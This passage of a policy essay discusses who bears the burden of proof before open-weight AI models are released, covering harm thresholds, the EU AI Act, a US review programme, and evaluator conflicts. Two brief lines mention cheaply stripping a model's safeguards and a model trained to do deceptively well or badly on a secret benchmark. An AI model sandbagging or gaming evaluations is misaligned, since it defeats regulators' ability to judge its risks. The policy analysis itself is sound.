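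A limit of 1% is very hard to test against. One approach would be to look at past releases, but even if all 37 families of open models in Paskov and colleagues' review had proved harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm from a comparable release would be about 8%, and that figure wouldn't really apply to a stronger model.

Testing the model itself helps more, but how much it helps depends on the share of harmful models that the test would catch. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of harm, and its test catches 80% of harmful models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is:

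(0.10 × 0.20)/(0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

To get below 1%, the test would have to catch about 91% of harmful models. Nobody knows whether any current test catches that many, because checking would require a collection of models known to have caused catastrophes, and none exists.

Reasonable reviewers also start with different estimates of the risk. If a test that catches 90% of dangerous models finds nothing, a reviewer who began with a 5% estimate that the model is dangerous ends at about 0.5% and would publish, while one who began at 20% ends at about 2.4% and would not. Both have seen the same results, and no available test can determine who is right.

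The outcome then depends on who has the burden of persuasion. If the developer must show that the chance of harm is below 1%, the weights stay private, and if the government must show that it is above 1%, the developer publishes them, because neither can meet its burden. For smaller harms, such as more spam, the limit might be 20% or 50%. Ordinary tests can often determine whether the chance of harm is below that limit, so it matters much less who has the burden.

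A weakness of the formula is that *H* is usually a guess. Two estimates of *H* that differ tenfold give limits that differ by nearly as much. A developer that chooses its own *H* after seeing the results can justify almost any release, so someone else should set the limit beforehand.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but on this one point it clearly bears the burden of persuasion, because the duties stay if the European Commission finds the argument inadequate.

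Developers of open models below that level don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers, provided they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, criticise this exemption for not requiring developers to be open about their datasets. That is slightly too harsh, because exempt developers must still publish a summary of the training content, though a summary is much less useful than the data.

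The exemption does not cover open models that pose systemic risk. Such a model needs the same evaluation as a closed one, including adversarial testing, and its developer must reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

But the developer doesn't need permission to publish. It produces the evidence and makes the first judgment. The Commission can later demand information, run its own evaluation, impose fines, or order the developer to withdraw or recall the model. Such an order is a serious power over a hosted model, but it would come too late to retrieve copies people had already downloaded, so the developer gets the benefit of any doubt at the time of release.

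The Act also barely addresses altered versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Someone who spends $1,200 removing GLM-5.3's safeguards uses far less than that.

### The American review programme

The American programme began with the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", partly using a classified benchmark. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of a model's development or publication.

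After the 30 days, the developer can go ahead even if the officials object. This is a little like the 60-day rule for new drugs before 1962, except that the FDA could refuse an application.

Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. According to a CNN report carried by the local station KQ2, around the time the export order took Anthropic's models offline, officials asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to partners the government had approved. MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because officials could use export controls against a company that doesn't cooperate.

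It is unclear whether the programme covers open models. The framework excluded them when officials presented it in August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework did not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks that bring a closed model under review. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. No public confirmation had followed by early December, so the exclusion is the last reported position.

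Extending the programme to open models would still leave out most of the strongest ones, which are Chinese, because it depends on developers' cooperation. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The government has produced its own evidence on Chinese models, but only after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

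The framework's secrecy makes it hard for a developer to prepare. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". That seems right, because a developer that could see the benchmark might train its model to do deceptively well, or badly, on it. Knowing who decides, and on what grounds, would not help the developer do this.

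It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. Axios reported that various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in each review. CAISI has since become CAISSI, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's main government contact for testing. Another CNN report, carried by KEYT, put its budget at under $15 million a year and its staff at about 30. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement would leave the centre poorly placed to judge a model if the White House also wants to promote American open models or punish a particular company.

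DeepSeek's internal policy is stricter on paper than either government's rules because it requires the ethics committee to approve the company's stronger models before release. But the company both produces and judges the evidence, and it can drop the policy at any time.

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | If it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch of a US medicine | The company or a petitioner | FDA | The drug stays on prescription |
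| EU, model with systemic risk | The developer | The developer first, the Commission later | The developer may publish |
| US review, closed model | Officials, using access the developer offers | Several government offices | The developer may release |
| US, open model, as last reported | Nobody has to | Nobody before release | The developer may publish |
| DeepSeek, stronger models | The company's evaluators | The company's committee | The weights stay private |

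### How much testing a regulator may demand

Evidence costs money, and EU law limits how much of it a regulator can require. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., Science, 2026) explains that a measure must serve the law's purpose with some minimum effectiveness (suitable), nothing less restrictive may work equally well (necessary), and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit (balanced).

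The rule binds the regulator, so even where the developer has to produce the evidence, the regulator must be able to justify asking for it. Mougán and colleagues warn that regulators have few methods for justifying these requests. They may rely on their own values and demand too little evidence or too much.

The Active Site laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, shows how the test might work. A regulator that wanted every developer to run one would have to ask:

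- **Is it suitable?** Only just, if a doubling is the effect that matters. A larger trial would serve the purpose better but cost more.
- **Is it necessary?** Probably not for a model that does worse at biology than existing open models even after worst-case testing, since the cheaper comparison already answers most of the question.
- **Is it balanced?** Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the model doubles the odds and that this would cause $1 billion of harm. The trial would then be expected to prevent 0.005 × 0.36 × $1 billion, or $1.8 million. That is slightly less than it costs, but the cost doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit, so the demand could stand. If the harm were $100 million, it could not.

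The probability and harm figures are invented, and a regulator would struggle to find real ones. The exercise still shows why requiring the same tests for every model would be hard to defend. It would be easier on small developers to give all models near the frontier a cheap screening test and require expensive studies only for those that do worryingly well on it.

Fees can help as well. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, whatever the agency decides, but a small company can get the fee waived for its first application.

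Small developers also complain that their larger rivals know the American programme's rules and they don't. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the August meeting where officials previewed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview left out most open-source developers.

### Evidence from interested parties

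If the people who want a restriction have to produce the evidence, much of it will come from companies that sell closed models, because they have the money, the staff and the motive. Independent tests mostly confirmed Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, which is a good reason to check rivals' evidence instead of dismissing it. Opponents of restrictions lobby too. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion of open models came partly from a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

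Outside evaluators have a conflict of interest when the developer picks and pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred factories and published the results in 2013. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

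The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Concordia AI's contract with DeepSeek included one of those changes, a fee agreed in advance, but DeepSeek still chose the evaluator. A regulator could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on developers. But so few organisations can do this work that a developer might often be assigned one that has advised it before.

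### Splitting the burden

One way out of the deadlock is to have each side prove what it is best placed to know. The developer has the weights, so it would prove facts about the model, such as what altered versions can do and how much they cost to make. Whoever wants to restrict the model, usually a government, would have to prove that the restriction would work, because it has better information about attackers, foreign models and its own ability to enforce a ban.

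The formula can accommodate this. Let *e* be the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent. If the government restricts a harmful model, the remaining share, 1 − *e*, happens anyway. Publishing is then better when:

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *eH*)

With *H* at 99 times *B*, the limits are:

| Share of harm the restriction prevents | Publish if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
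| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

The standard for the developer therefore depends on how much harm the government can prove a restriction would prevent. The developer whose clean test left a 2.2% chance of harm would have to keep its weights private if a restriction prevented half the harm, but could publish them if it prevented only a tenth.

If an American company wanted to publish a model equal to China's GLM-5.3 a month after GLM-5.3 came out, it could not show that its model was unable to build working attacks. But the government would struggle to show that blocking the release would do much good, since attackers would already have GLM-5.3, so the company could probably publish. The government's case would be much stronger for a model well ahead of anything open, at least for the months until open models caught up.

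Supporters of a ban would have to bring better evidence than they have so far. MacCarthy points out that gun bans save lives even though some criminals still get guns. That is a reason to think *e* is above zero, but he doesn't estimate how many attackers a ban on open weights would stop. The studies of pseudoephedrine are closer to what a government would need, because they measured the effect of limiting sales.

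American drug law splits the burden of proof when the FDA wants to withdraw an approval. In 2000 the agency proposed withdrawing its approval of Baytril, an antibiotic that poultry farmers put in drinking water, because resistant bacteria from the birds could infect people. The FDA first had to produce evidence that raised serious questions about safety. The manufacturer, Bayer, then had to show that the drug was safe. Bayer failed, and the approval ended in 2005. Farmers could use the drug in the meantime. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of reviewing open weights, because they can't be recalled once published. A government would therefore have to decide before publication whether the evidence raises serious safety questions and, if so, whether the model has been shown to be safe.

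Splitting the burden of proof still requires a default for cases where the developer can't show that the model is safe and the government can't show that a restriction would help. Under the rule as stated, the government loses those cases, so the split favours openness more than it first appears to. Those who want strict proof of safety could accept the split if the government needed only reasonable grounds to expect a useful delay, such as one long enough for vendors to fix the flaws the model can find. Otherwise, each developer could argue that restricting its model wouldn't help because another developer would soon release a similar one, and nobody would ever have to wait.

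The split also requires a judge who is not one of the parties. A drug company can challenge an FDA rejection in court, but the June order creates no rights that a developer could enforce there. The officials who would argue for holding a model back might well also decide whether they had proved their case.
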